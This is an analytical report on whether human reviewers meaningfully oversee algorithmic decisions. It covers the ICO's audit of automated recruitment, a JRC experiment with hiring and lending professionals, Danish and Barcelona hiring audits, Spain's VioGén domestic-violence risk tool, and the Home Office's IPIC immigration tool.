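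The ICO describes its results more sweepingly than its numbers support. It writes that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but that the evidence indicated the decisions were solely automated. It reached that conclusion about 16 of the 37 employers, or 43%. It saw no clear evidence of solely automated decisions at the others, though this doesn't establish that people made every decision there. Some of the employers it first contacted had stopped using automated recruitment.

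### Red, amber and green

One of the ICO's case studies shows how a manager can follow a process that looks like human review without reviewing most of the decisions. Applicants answer questions set by a recruitment tool, which gives each an overall score of red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see everyone's scores and answers, and has been trained to review all the scores.

In practice, the manager looks at the green applicants first, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the manager had "rubber-stamped" these rejections, which made them solely automated decisions under Article 22, even though a human carried them out.

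Nothing in this account suggests that the manager lacked the power to advance an applicant rated red or the information to see that the score was wrong, since the answers were available on the same system. But the manager lacked the time or the inclination to read them, and the training had provided neither.

The ICO's conclusion covers only the red applicants, but its test can be applied to the other groups too.

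| Score | What the manager does | Who in effect decides | Mistakes the manager could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gives these applicants priority | The manager, if they consider the answers | Weak applicants with high scores |
| Amber | Reviews some | The manager for those reviewed, otherwise the tool | Only those among the applicants reviewed |
| Red | Glances, then rejects | The tool | Hardly any of the strong applicants with low scores |

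The employer is also likely to misjudge how well this process works. Suppose the tool wrongly gives green scores to 10 weak applicants and red scores to 20 strong ones. The manager reads the green applications closely and turns down 8 of the weak applicants, but rejects all 20 strong ones. The manager has caught 80% of the tool's mistakes among the green applications, but only 27% of its mistakes overall (8 of 30). Interviews may expose the two weak applicants who got through, but nobody at the company will meet the 20 strong applicants. The employer's experience will therefore suggest that the tool rarely makes mistakes and that the manager catches most of them.

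A hiring round can also include both automated and human decisions at different stages. In an example from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a tool emails a rejection to everyone below a minimum score, which is a solely automated decision. The tool ranks the rest, and managers interview those at the top. A manager then rejects the others by hand without considering every application, which the ICO also counts as solely automated. Only applicants interviewed face to face get a decision with meaningful human involvement. The employer could truthfully say that managers choose whom to hire, but that would describe how a small minority of applicants were treated.

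### Setting up the tool and reviewing its decisions

Some employers' staff had helped to configure their tools, for example by deciding how much weight to give adaptability or resourcefulness. The ICO does not accept this alone as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone applies. A manager who sets the weights has not checked whether the tool scored a particular applicant correctly. Even with sensible weights, the score can be wrong, perhaps because the applicant described relevant experience in unusual words.

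The ICO takes a different view of what employers call "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions about essential requirements, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK. In its view, software that rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer is not making a solely automated decision, because it only enforces a fixed rule that a human chose and does not evaluate the applicant.

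This distinction is practical, since few people would want a manager to deliberate over an applicant who cannot legally take the job. It works less well for applicants who misread the question or hold a foreign qualification equivalent to the one required, because they lose the job just as someone with a low score does. The CJEU read "decision" broadly in the SCHUFA case, so a regulator in the EU might draw the distinction differently.

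### How far the evidence goes

The ICO learned things from employers that it could not have learned from the tools' developers. It had audited developers for a 2024 report and noted that many did not design or market their products to make decisions, but this did not show how a manager with hundreds of applications would use them. Employers' documents would not have shown this either. A privacy notice can state that managers review applications without showing how many they open, and one that the ICO examined stated only that screening "may be automated".

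The ICO relied on what employers told it, on demonstrations and on documents. It does not report observing managers at work, and it gives no figures from system logs, such as how many low-scoring applications managers opened or how long they spent on them. Given this evidence, it was right to say only that 16 employers were "likely" making solely automated decisions.

The 43% figure is also not a reliable estimate of how common the practice is in the UK. The ICO looked for employers that seemed to use automated recruitment, so its sample should contain more solely automated decisions than a random one would. But employers have an incentive to present their review to the regulator as thorough, which would make the figure too low. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.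 Zinc sells to recruiters, so it is not an ideal source, but its result suggests that the 16 employers are not unusual.

The biggest gap in the ICO's findings is how often reviewers caught errors and how many good applicants lost out. The ICO looked at how employers organised their hiring, not at outcomes, and it did not fully explore how accurate the tools were. But in the red, amber and green case, any errors in the rejected applicants' scores went almost unchecked, because a manager who didn't read an application could hardly notice that its score was wrong.

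There is some evidence that such errors occur. In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources*, which covers tests of two AI recruitment platforms. *Humanless Resources* reports that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts, and scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones even when the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. Two platforms cannot represent the whole market, but an applicant whose score changes between attempts has particular reason to want a human to read the application.

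Some employers could have collected better evidence themselves. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* chapter describes another tool that labels people red, amber or green. The employer said a red score did not necessarily rule anyone out, but it did not track how often a human reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. Counting those offers would have been an easy way to test the claim, although, like any override rate, the count could not have shown whether managers picked the right people.

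Other employers did better, and many reported testing tools for bias before buying them or monitoring the results afterwards, in some cases every month. These checks cannot make up for the lack of individual review, because a person may be harmed by a mistake that has nothing to do with the group they belong to.

### Review everyone or admit to automation

The ICO says employers must either make sure that a human is meaningfully involved in each decision about each applicant, or accept that some decisions are solely automated and apply the legal safeguards. An employer that properly reviews only the promising applicants cannot treat the whole process as having meaningful human involvement.

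If the company with 10,000 applications spent five minutes reviewing each one, the work would take 833 hours, or about 22 weeks for one full-time employee. The ICO acknowledges that employers buy these tools to avoid such work. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, calls the requirement a high bar that will often be impractical for employers with many applications, and predicts that many will have to accept the "solely automated" label.

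The objection is right about the burden, but that is a reason to choose the other option, not to call a glance a review. Even when managers read every application, a tool can save them some time, for instance by putting the applicant's answers in one place. Reading everything would not guarantee better decisions, since a tired manager on the 400th application may do worse than the software. Experiments can test whether people correct a hiring tool's recommendations when they do look at them.

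Employers that accepted the label of automated decision-making would at least be telling applicants the truth, which many applicants are not told now. According to the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* chapter, employers lacked the required safeguards largely because they believed that a human was already involved. Their mistake about the manager's role left applicants without a chance to have someone correct the tool's errors. One employer that did acknowledge its automated decisions told applicants by email that they could ask for human intervention, but had no way of handling the requests.

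Safeguards would take much less staff time than universal review. If the company rejected 9,900 people and 1% of them asked for a human review, the reviews would take about eight hours at five minutes each. But applicants have to ask, and employers almost always told the ICO that rejected applicants rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Some applicants may not have known that software had rejected them.

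Some rejected applicants would have no way to tell that the software had made a mistake. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance that predates the new law, gives the example of software that removes applicants for a graduate job who do not meet the stated minimum criteria. The software is 99.9% accurate, so it might wrongly remove 20 of 20,000 applicants. Those 20 can compare their qualifications with the criteria and complain, but someone given a low score for resourcefulness has nothing to compare it with. An employer that relies on complaints to find errors in such scores will miss most of them unless its own staff also read some of the rejected applications.

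The law requires employers to enable human intervention but does not specify how thorough it must be. If a manager opens a complaint, sees the red score and confirms it, they have intervened in some sense but have repeated the original problem.

### Enforcement since the report

The ICO wrote to the employers it thought were making solely automated decisions and gave them a deadline to improve. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations, and the ICO asked them for evidence that they had done so. It has not named the employers, so outsiders cannot check what changed. The law firm DLA Piper, in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), advised employers to treat the ICO's report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

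Penalties under the EU's version of the law can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22, though that case was not about recruitment.

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. Authorities that volunteer will examine how employers using candidate-screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access to information. They could ask employers for the records missing from the British findings, including those that show how many low-scoring applications managers opened, how long they spent on each and how many of those applicants they put through.

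## An experiment with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The ICO found that many British managers rarely looked at applicants with low scores, but it could not show what happens when a professional considers an applicant alongside a system's advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this in an experiment with 1,411 professionals from human resources and retail banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that the professionals followed a system that discriminated by gender and nationality as often as they followed one designed not to.

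### Twelve pairs of applicants

The researchers first recruited real applicants, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who completed two tasks in February 2023. In one, which stood in for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. In the other, they decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300. They could return any amount, including nothing, and on average chose to repay 108 points.

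The researchers then trained simple machine-learning models to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the most. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an "interview" score from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "discriminatory" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the models' accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%.

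That summer, each professional compared 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. A group of 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. All saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with AI also saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, so those using the discriminatory system could see that a man had gained marks for being a man. The researchers had told them that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and that they were free to disregard it.

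The professionals' choices affected their own pay. When hiring, they earned four points for each sum a chosen applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points. When lending, they earned whatever the applicant repaid. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and the average bonus was about €6 for hiring and €4.40 for lending.

Nobody can tell from one choice of a German over an Italian whether it was discriminatory, so the researchers looked for patterns across nearly 17,000 choices. Their statistical model was roughly:

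chance of choosing applicant A = 50% + *g* + *n* + effects of age, education, income and interview

Here *g* is the advantage of being a woman when the other applicant is a man, and *n* is the advantage of being Italian when the other is German. Both change sign when the applicants swap places. *g* drops out when the applicants have the same gender, and *n* drops out when they have the same nationality. If gender and nationality made no difference, both would be zero.

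### What "55%" measured

Early accounts of the results seem to conflict. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reported that overseers followed AI advice in 55% of cases. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a Commission article, said overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

According to the full report, when the system graded one applicant two levels above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Someone who followed the system in one choice out of ten and tossed a coin for the other nine would also reach 55% (10% + half of 90%). "Largely ignored" is therefore the better description, although the advice still had a small effect after the researchers accounted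 for the applicants' characteristics.

Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money.

| Average result per applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: correct sums by applicants the professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by applicants the professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
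| Lending: points repaid by applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and AI advice did not improve their results. The models' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers kept no separate group of applicants for a final test. In a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it would improve the decision. Article 14 warns only about the opposite tendency, automation bias.

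### When the overseer shares the system's bias

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a comparable man, although 51% of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. An Italian had about a 47% chance of being chosen over a comparable German, but this difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Professionals were also less likely to choose someone from the other country. The banking professionals, analysed separately, showed no clear bias by gender or nationality.

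The fair AI removed the preference for women. According to the conference paper, the discriminatory AI turned that preference into one for men. The full report is less consistent. One passage describes only a smaller bias against men, and the report shows a reversal most clearly among male professionals.

The results for nationality were different. The fair AI left German professionals' bias against Italians unchanged, which is unsurprising because it did not grade nationality and so did nothing to counter their preference. The discriminatory AI made Italians less likely to be chosen, and its effect was greatest among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding on their own.

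So the system and the professionals had opposite biases on gender and largely the same bias on nationality. An overseer with the opposite bias may accidentally offset some of the system's discrimination, but one who shares its bias is no check on it, because the discriminatory output looks right to them. If a system marks down a capable Italian, a manager who already expects less of Italians has no reason to be suspicious. The same manager is more likely to object when the system ranks an Italian first, so their overrides can add discrimination. Adding a second overseer with the same bias would not help.

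The researchers also tested whether accurate advice, even if fair, could help managers apply their own preferences more precisely, a concern the economist Khan raised in 2023. For example, a manager who slightly prefers men but judges ability poorly will sometimes hire a woman by mistake, and accurate advice could prevent those mistakes. In the experiment, however, professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

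### A direct test of Article 14's aim

The professionals' choices were worse for both women and Italians with the discriminatory system than with the fair one. If the professionals had protected applicants from discrimination, as Article 14 intends, their choices should have been about as fair with either system.

The professionals had much of what Article 14 expects a provider to supply. They knew the system's main weakness, could see how each characteristic affected the grade, and could disregard the advice without asking anyone. The researchers had also quizzed them on whether the system discriminated. Yet the two groups afterwards rated their systems as equally fair. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so an employer that asked its overseers how much they relied on the AI would have learned little about what they did.

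The professionals almost certainly treated women better than the discriminatory system would have on its own, because they disregarded nearly all of its advice. But that included the useful advice about who would do well, so an employer could get the same protection by not buying the system.

### Company interests and the proposed remedies

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Interviewees often put their employer's instructions ahead of their own doubts, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

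The interviews involved 13 volunteers, so they cannot show how common such views are. But they suggest why awareness of bias may change little. An overseer who notices discrimination but thinks the employer wants it lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and an explanation on the screen will not change those intentions.

The professionals also believed that they could judge "soft" qualities better than AI, but they had little chance to prove it in the experiment because they never met the applicants. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and information about how their past decisions had turned out.

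Gaudeul and colleagues propose that organisations supply both, and that they train overseers about bias, record the reasons for overrides and check those overrides for patterns. The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), adds that decision-makers should have data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment tested none of these remedies. Having to record reasons could deter overrides, as Sterz and colleagues warned, unless overseers must also justify some of the recommendations they accept. Feedback is easier to give in lending, where a bank eventually learns whether the people it lent to repaid.

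The proposal with the most direct support is to test final decisions for fairness after people have acted on the AI's advice. A provider that tested only the fair model would have found that the model ignored nationality, but would have missed the German professionals' continuing bias against Italians.

### Differences from real hiring

A poor choice cost a professional only a few euros, and no one's career or home was at stake. The professionals did not have to satisfy a manager or answer to rejected applicants. They made all their choices in one sitting and were never told the results, so they could not learn when to trust the system. They were also using six facts about each person to predict who would be good at adding numbers, which is very different from reading a CV or interviewing someone.

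These differences could change the results in either direction. Someone who might have to defend a decision to an employment tribunal may discriminate less, but may also find it safer to agree with the software. A recruiter with hundreds of applications has more reason to rely on a tool than a volunteer with 12 pairs. In the University of Washington experiments described earlier, people followed biased hiring recommendations about 90% of the time. The 55% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much recruiters elsewhere will rely on AI. But in other settings too, professionals can know a system is biased, be free to overrule it and still make less fair decisions with it than with a fair one.

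### Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found a more encouraging result in real recruitment. It analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 20 suitable people. An AI tool first offers a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter can consult or skip. Recruiters consulted the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695.

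Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely than men to hear about a job. For the AI alone, they calculated what would have happened if the portal had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of its list.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
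|---|---|
| AI alone: top of the list | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone: skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter and AI together | 0.854 |
| – candidates contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – candidates found in the recruiter's own later search | 0.876 |

The combination did best, but the recruiters chose which vacancies to use the AI for, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore partly reflect the kinds of job involved. The AI's own top recommendations were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters consulted it (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which weakly supports this explanation.

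A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters consulted the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters' choices reduced the AI's imbalance but did not eliminate it. American child-welfare screeners (discussed in a later section) appear to have similarly narrowed a racial disparity in an algorithm's recommendations.

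It is less clear why recruiters' later searches were the most balanced. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list influenced how recruiters searched, but they could not observe this. They also found that the ratio was higher among candidates whose CVs recruiters opened, and among those they contacted, than among those they only saw. They attribute this to closer scrutiny. If they are right, a heavy workload could make selection less fair as well as less accurate.

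Unlike the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters. A CV can still give clues, but a recruiter who preferred men would have found it harder to act on that preference. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio. The Danish result may therefore depend on hiding information that the professionals in Italy and Germany could see.

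The ratios compare contacted candidates with everyone whose CV was online, qualified or not, so recruiters on a portal with many vacancies for electricians would contact more men even if every recruiter were fair. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing people within the same field, and men still had the advantage in 85% of the 87 job categories. For example, recruiters contacted female electricians at 59% of the rate for male electricians. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company does not know who was eventually hired, but more balanced selections drew no fewer positive responses.

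### Five years of shortlists in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches registered jobseekers with employers. The figures looked fair overall, but not when broken down. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. For each vacancy, one agency analyst chooses search terms, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist. The employer makes the final choice.

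Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that compared only these two figures would have missed the problem that appeared in the shortlists.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
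| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work and worse for full-time and better-paid work. The overall gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, but the gap shrank proportionally more, so the general decline does not fully explain the change. An audit of either year alone would have been misleading about the other.

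People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data included none of them. They may never have registered, a search practice may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the dataset. Whatever the cause, even an analyst who carefully reviews the profiles on the screen will not notice people who never appear there.

The audit cannot show whether human review made matters better or worse. The data contain no skills, qualifications or work experience, so some of the gaps could reflect differences between candidates. The agency had no access to TalentClue's ranking method and kept no record of analysts' search terms or their reasons for leaving someone out. The platform lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether analysts did so. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of the platform from those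 of the analysts, the candidates and the employers.

Barcelona Activa could answer part of that question in future by saving each search, the profiles it returned and the resulting shortlist. Kaya and Bogers were able to compare the Danish recruiters with the AI tool they used because Jobindex had kept the tool's list and a log of whom each recruiter viewed and contacted.

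## Police and immigration tools whose advice staff may refuse

Spain's Interior Ministry and Britain's Home Office run tools with higher stakes than Jobindex's and have published much less about how staff use them. The Spanish tool, VioGén, estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Police can raise its score, but according to a much-repeated figure they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases. The British tool, IPIC, recommends immigration cases for action. Caseworkers can refuse its recommendations, but they have to give an explanation only when they refuse.

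### How VioGén scores a case

When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer goes through an online form with her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a version with 39 items, covering the severity of earlier assaults, the aggressor's behaviour, the victim's vulnerability and aggravating factors. The officer marks each item as present or absent, and can draw on police databases, witnesses and physical evidence. A formula turns the answers into a risk score, giving more weight to items that research has linked to repeat attacks. The psychologist in charge of the system declined to disclose the exact formula.

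For most of its history VioGén had five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls and occasional discreet checks. At the higher levels police may patrol near the woman's home, track the aggressor's movements or, in extreme cases, guard her around the clock. The level also determines how soon police must review the case. Under rules from 2019, summarised in a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, police had 90 days to review a case scored negligible, 60 days for low, 30 for medium, seven for high and 72 hours for extreme. A mistakenly low score therefore leaves a woman with less protection and delays the review that could correct it.

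Officers can raise the score by hand if they think it is too low. Since March 2019 the system has run a second calculation, which estimates the risk of a lethal assault and can raise the score automatically.

Lobna Hemid, a mother of four, went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. A 2024 New York Times investigation, carried by The Star, reports that an officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her husband largely ignored it. He killed her seven weeks after the assault, before the 60-day deadline for reassessing a low-risk case.

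A police report noted that Hemid was tired during the questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said nobody had interviewed them. The officer who could have overruled the score was relying on the same incomplete information that had produced it. To correct such a score, an officer has to find information that is missing from the form.

### Where the 95% comes from

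*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same percentage ten years later, but the article does not specify the period or data behind it. The officials may have made a new count or repeated the old one.

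The figure is also easy to misstate, because Eticas describes it first as the share of the time that the score remains unaltered and then as the share of police officers who chose not to alter it. If 95% of officers never changed a score and the other 5% changed one occasionally, the override rate would be far below 5%.

The system has changed a great deal since 2014. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled when the 2019 version came in, according to the official in charge. VioGén-2 followed in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The trade union CCOO notes that the new protocol abolished the "negligible" risk level, so the lowest possible rating is now "low".

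These changes automate some of what officers previously did by hand. Officers who used to move women from negligible to low no longer need to, so the override rate could fall even if officers were paying just as much attention. A better formula might also leave them with fewer scores to correct. There appears to be no published override rate for VioGén-2, and the 2014 figure is a poor substitute.

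Police were also following more cases in 2024, with 101,962 in total, up 22.3% from the year before, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. A police union says that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the score as their workload increases.

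### What the 95% shows

If the figure is still roughly right, VioGén's score nearly always becomes the official risk level. But an override rate doesn't show whether officers accept the scores because the tool is accurate or because they aren't paying attention. For example, two police stations could each override 5% of scores. Officers at one might speak to neighbours, check earlier reports and conclude that the score is reasonable in 95 cases out of 100. Officers at the other might confirm every score without thinking, except in the five cases out of 100 where the woman has visible injuries.

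The tool's known accuracy does not settle which description is closer to the truth. A 2017 study by the team that runs VioGén put its "area under the curve" at between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. Chance would give 0.5, so VioGén does clearly better than that, but it still ranks the two women wrongly about a fifth to a third of the time. Officers therefore have room to improve on its scores, but they may not be able to tell which ones to raise. Eticas also points out that people who helped develop VioGén, or who have ties to the ministry and police, conducted most of the research on it.

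A wrong risk score is harder to identify than a wrong face match. According to Interior Ministry figures, about 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low have reported further harm. If "low" means a risk of about one in seven, the rating can be correct for the group even though one in seven of its members is harmed again. An officer can improve on the score by recognising that a particular woman is at higher risk than others with the same answers, perhaps because a neighbour has described a threat that the woman was afraid to mention.

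Officers can also influence the score before it appears. If an answer is doubtful, an officer can mark a risk factor as present or absent depending on how worried they are about the woman. The log would then show that the officer accepted the score, even though the officer's judgement helped produce it. So the 95% figure could make the police look more passive than they are. It could also hide poor judgement, if officers fill in the form carelessly and then accept the result.

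Once the police have accepted a score, others may rely on it too. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly. A judge is supposed to be a further safeguard, but adds little protection if they treat the score as evidence that the police have already examined the danger. Hemid's brother-in-law said that when he asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police would do nothing because her score was low.

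### The 98 homicides

By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not disclose their scores, so the New York Times used reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. These gave the scores of 98 of the victims, and VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk.

The figure is a good reason to investigate those cases, but it is not an error rate, because the review started with women who had been killed and looked back at their scores. An officer deciding whether to trust a low score needs to know what share of women with low scores are later killed. If the 56% held for all 247 victims, and 83% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 had low or negligible scores (the share among active cases in 2024), then about 139 of some 676,000 women with such scores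 were killed, or roughly one in 5,000. The true rate could be quite different, but it would still be very small, and even an excellent officer would struggle to identify the few women who will be killed.

The same 83% suggests that the scores are related to the risk of homicide. If they were unrelated, about 81 of the 98 victims should have had low or negligible scores, but 55 did. This comparison is rough because the homicides and the 83% come from different periods, and because police protection may have prevented some killings of women with high scores.

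The main problem with using these cases to judge the officers is that their successes are missing. If an officer raised a low score and the extra patrols stopped a murder, that woman is not among the 98. Other alarming counts have the same limitation. *El Mundo* reported in 2014 that 14 of 15 women killed that year after reporting their aggressor had low or "non-specific" risk scores. More recently, the Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, called for a review of VioGén-2's protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings.

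The ministry objects to counting homicides by score, saying that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. That is a fair criticism of the figure of 55, but the ministry holds the dates and scores needed for a better analysis.

To find out whether officers improve on VioGén, a researcher would need:

- the score that VioGén calculated and the level the officer finally set, with the reason for any change
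- the answers on the form, including any that the officer later corrected
- the protection that police actually provided
- later attacks on all the women assessed, whatever their score
- the version of the formula in use and the officer's caseload at the time
- new assessments of a random sample of cases by specialists who have not seen the score

The specialists are needed because later attacks alone are not a reliable test of an officer's decision. If an officer raises a score and no attack follows, the officer may have exaggerated the danger, or the patrols may have prevented an attack. Specialists who look at the same evidence without knowing the score or what happened afterwards can at least say whether they would have raised it. They can also be wrong, but their judgement does not depend on whether the patrols worked.

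### IPIC and the cost of saying no

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool searches immigration records and recommends which case staff should consider next and for what action. It uses written rules to include or exclude records, and lists the results in order of priority. Managers can narrow the results. Staff then accept a recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not.

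Privacy International spent a year using freedom-of-information requests to obtain redacted manuals and training guides for the tool. These are now attached to its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). *Automating the hostile environment*, its initial analysis, found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

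A simple calculation shows how strongly the need to explain a rejection could deter staff from making one, a risk that Sterz and colleagues warned about. Suppose a caseworker considers it equally bad to accept a wrong recommendation and to reject a right one, and would spend *L* minutes to avoid either mistake. The explanation takes *c* minutes, and the caseworker thinks the recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. Accepting has an expected cost of *pL*, while rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*. Rejecting is therefore worthwhile only if

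*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*)

If caseworkers did not have to explain rejecting a recommendation, they would reject any that was more likely wrong than right. If the explanation takes four minutes, a caseworker who would spend 100 minutes to avoid a mistake still rejects any recommendation with more than a 52% chance of being wrong. One who would spend only 10 minutes needs to be more than 70% sure that it is wrong. One who would spend only four minutes has no reason to reject it even when certain. The requirement has the greatest effect on staff who are too busy to care much about any one case, and the migrant bears the consequences.

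Asking staff to explain rejections can reveal faults in the tool's rules, and it discourages them from rejecting recommendations merely to clear their queue. But the Home Office could get the same benefits with less pressure to accept, for example by offering staff a short list of common reasons for rejection and asking them to explain a random sample of acceptances.

The time limits are harder to interpret. An acceptance that soon becomes final leaves less time to undo a mistake. But caseworkers could be more willing to reject if they have longer to change a rejection.

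### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office says that staff make the decisions. In evidence quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Accepting a recommendation does not itself cause any action, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system.

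The absence of acceptance targets matters, because review would be almost pointless if a manager expected staff to accept 95% of recommendations. But rejecting a recommendation still takes extra effort. Privacy International also points to casework backlogs and other targets, which could encourage staff to choose the quicker option even if nobody counts their rejections.

The separate step after acceptance is a stronger point in the Home Office's favour, because it gives staff another chance to notice a mistake and means that accepting can also create work. If the same caseworker carries out the action, rejecting with a short explanation may be quicker overall. If a colleague carries it out, the first caseworker saves time by accepting, and the colleague may assume that someone has already checked the case. The manuals' rule about explanations therefore shows that rejecting takes more effort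 at the moment of choice, but not how often staff accept bad recommendations as a result.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC influences. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens living in the UK. The Home Office replies that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and only suggests which case a caseworker should move forward. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a suggestion to look at someone's case for possible removal may lead to a removal decision without being one.

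A caseworker also cannot reject a recommendation that never appears, so if the rules leave out someone whose case needs attention, that person may wait longer. Errors in the underlying records are another problem. According to Privacy International, the Home Office has listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. A caseworker who checks a recommendation against the same faulty record is no more likely to spot the error than the officer who relied on Hemid's incomplete answers.

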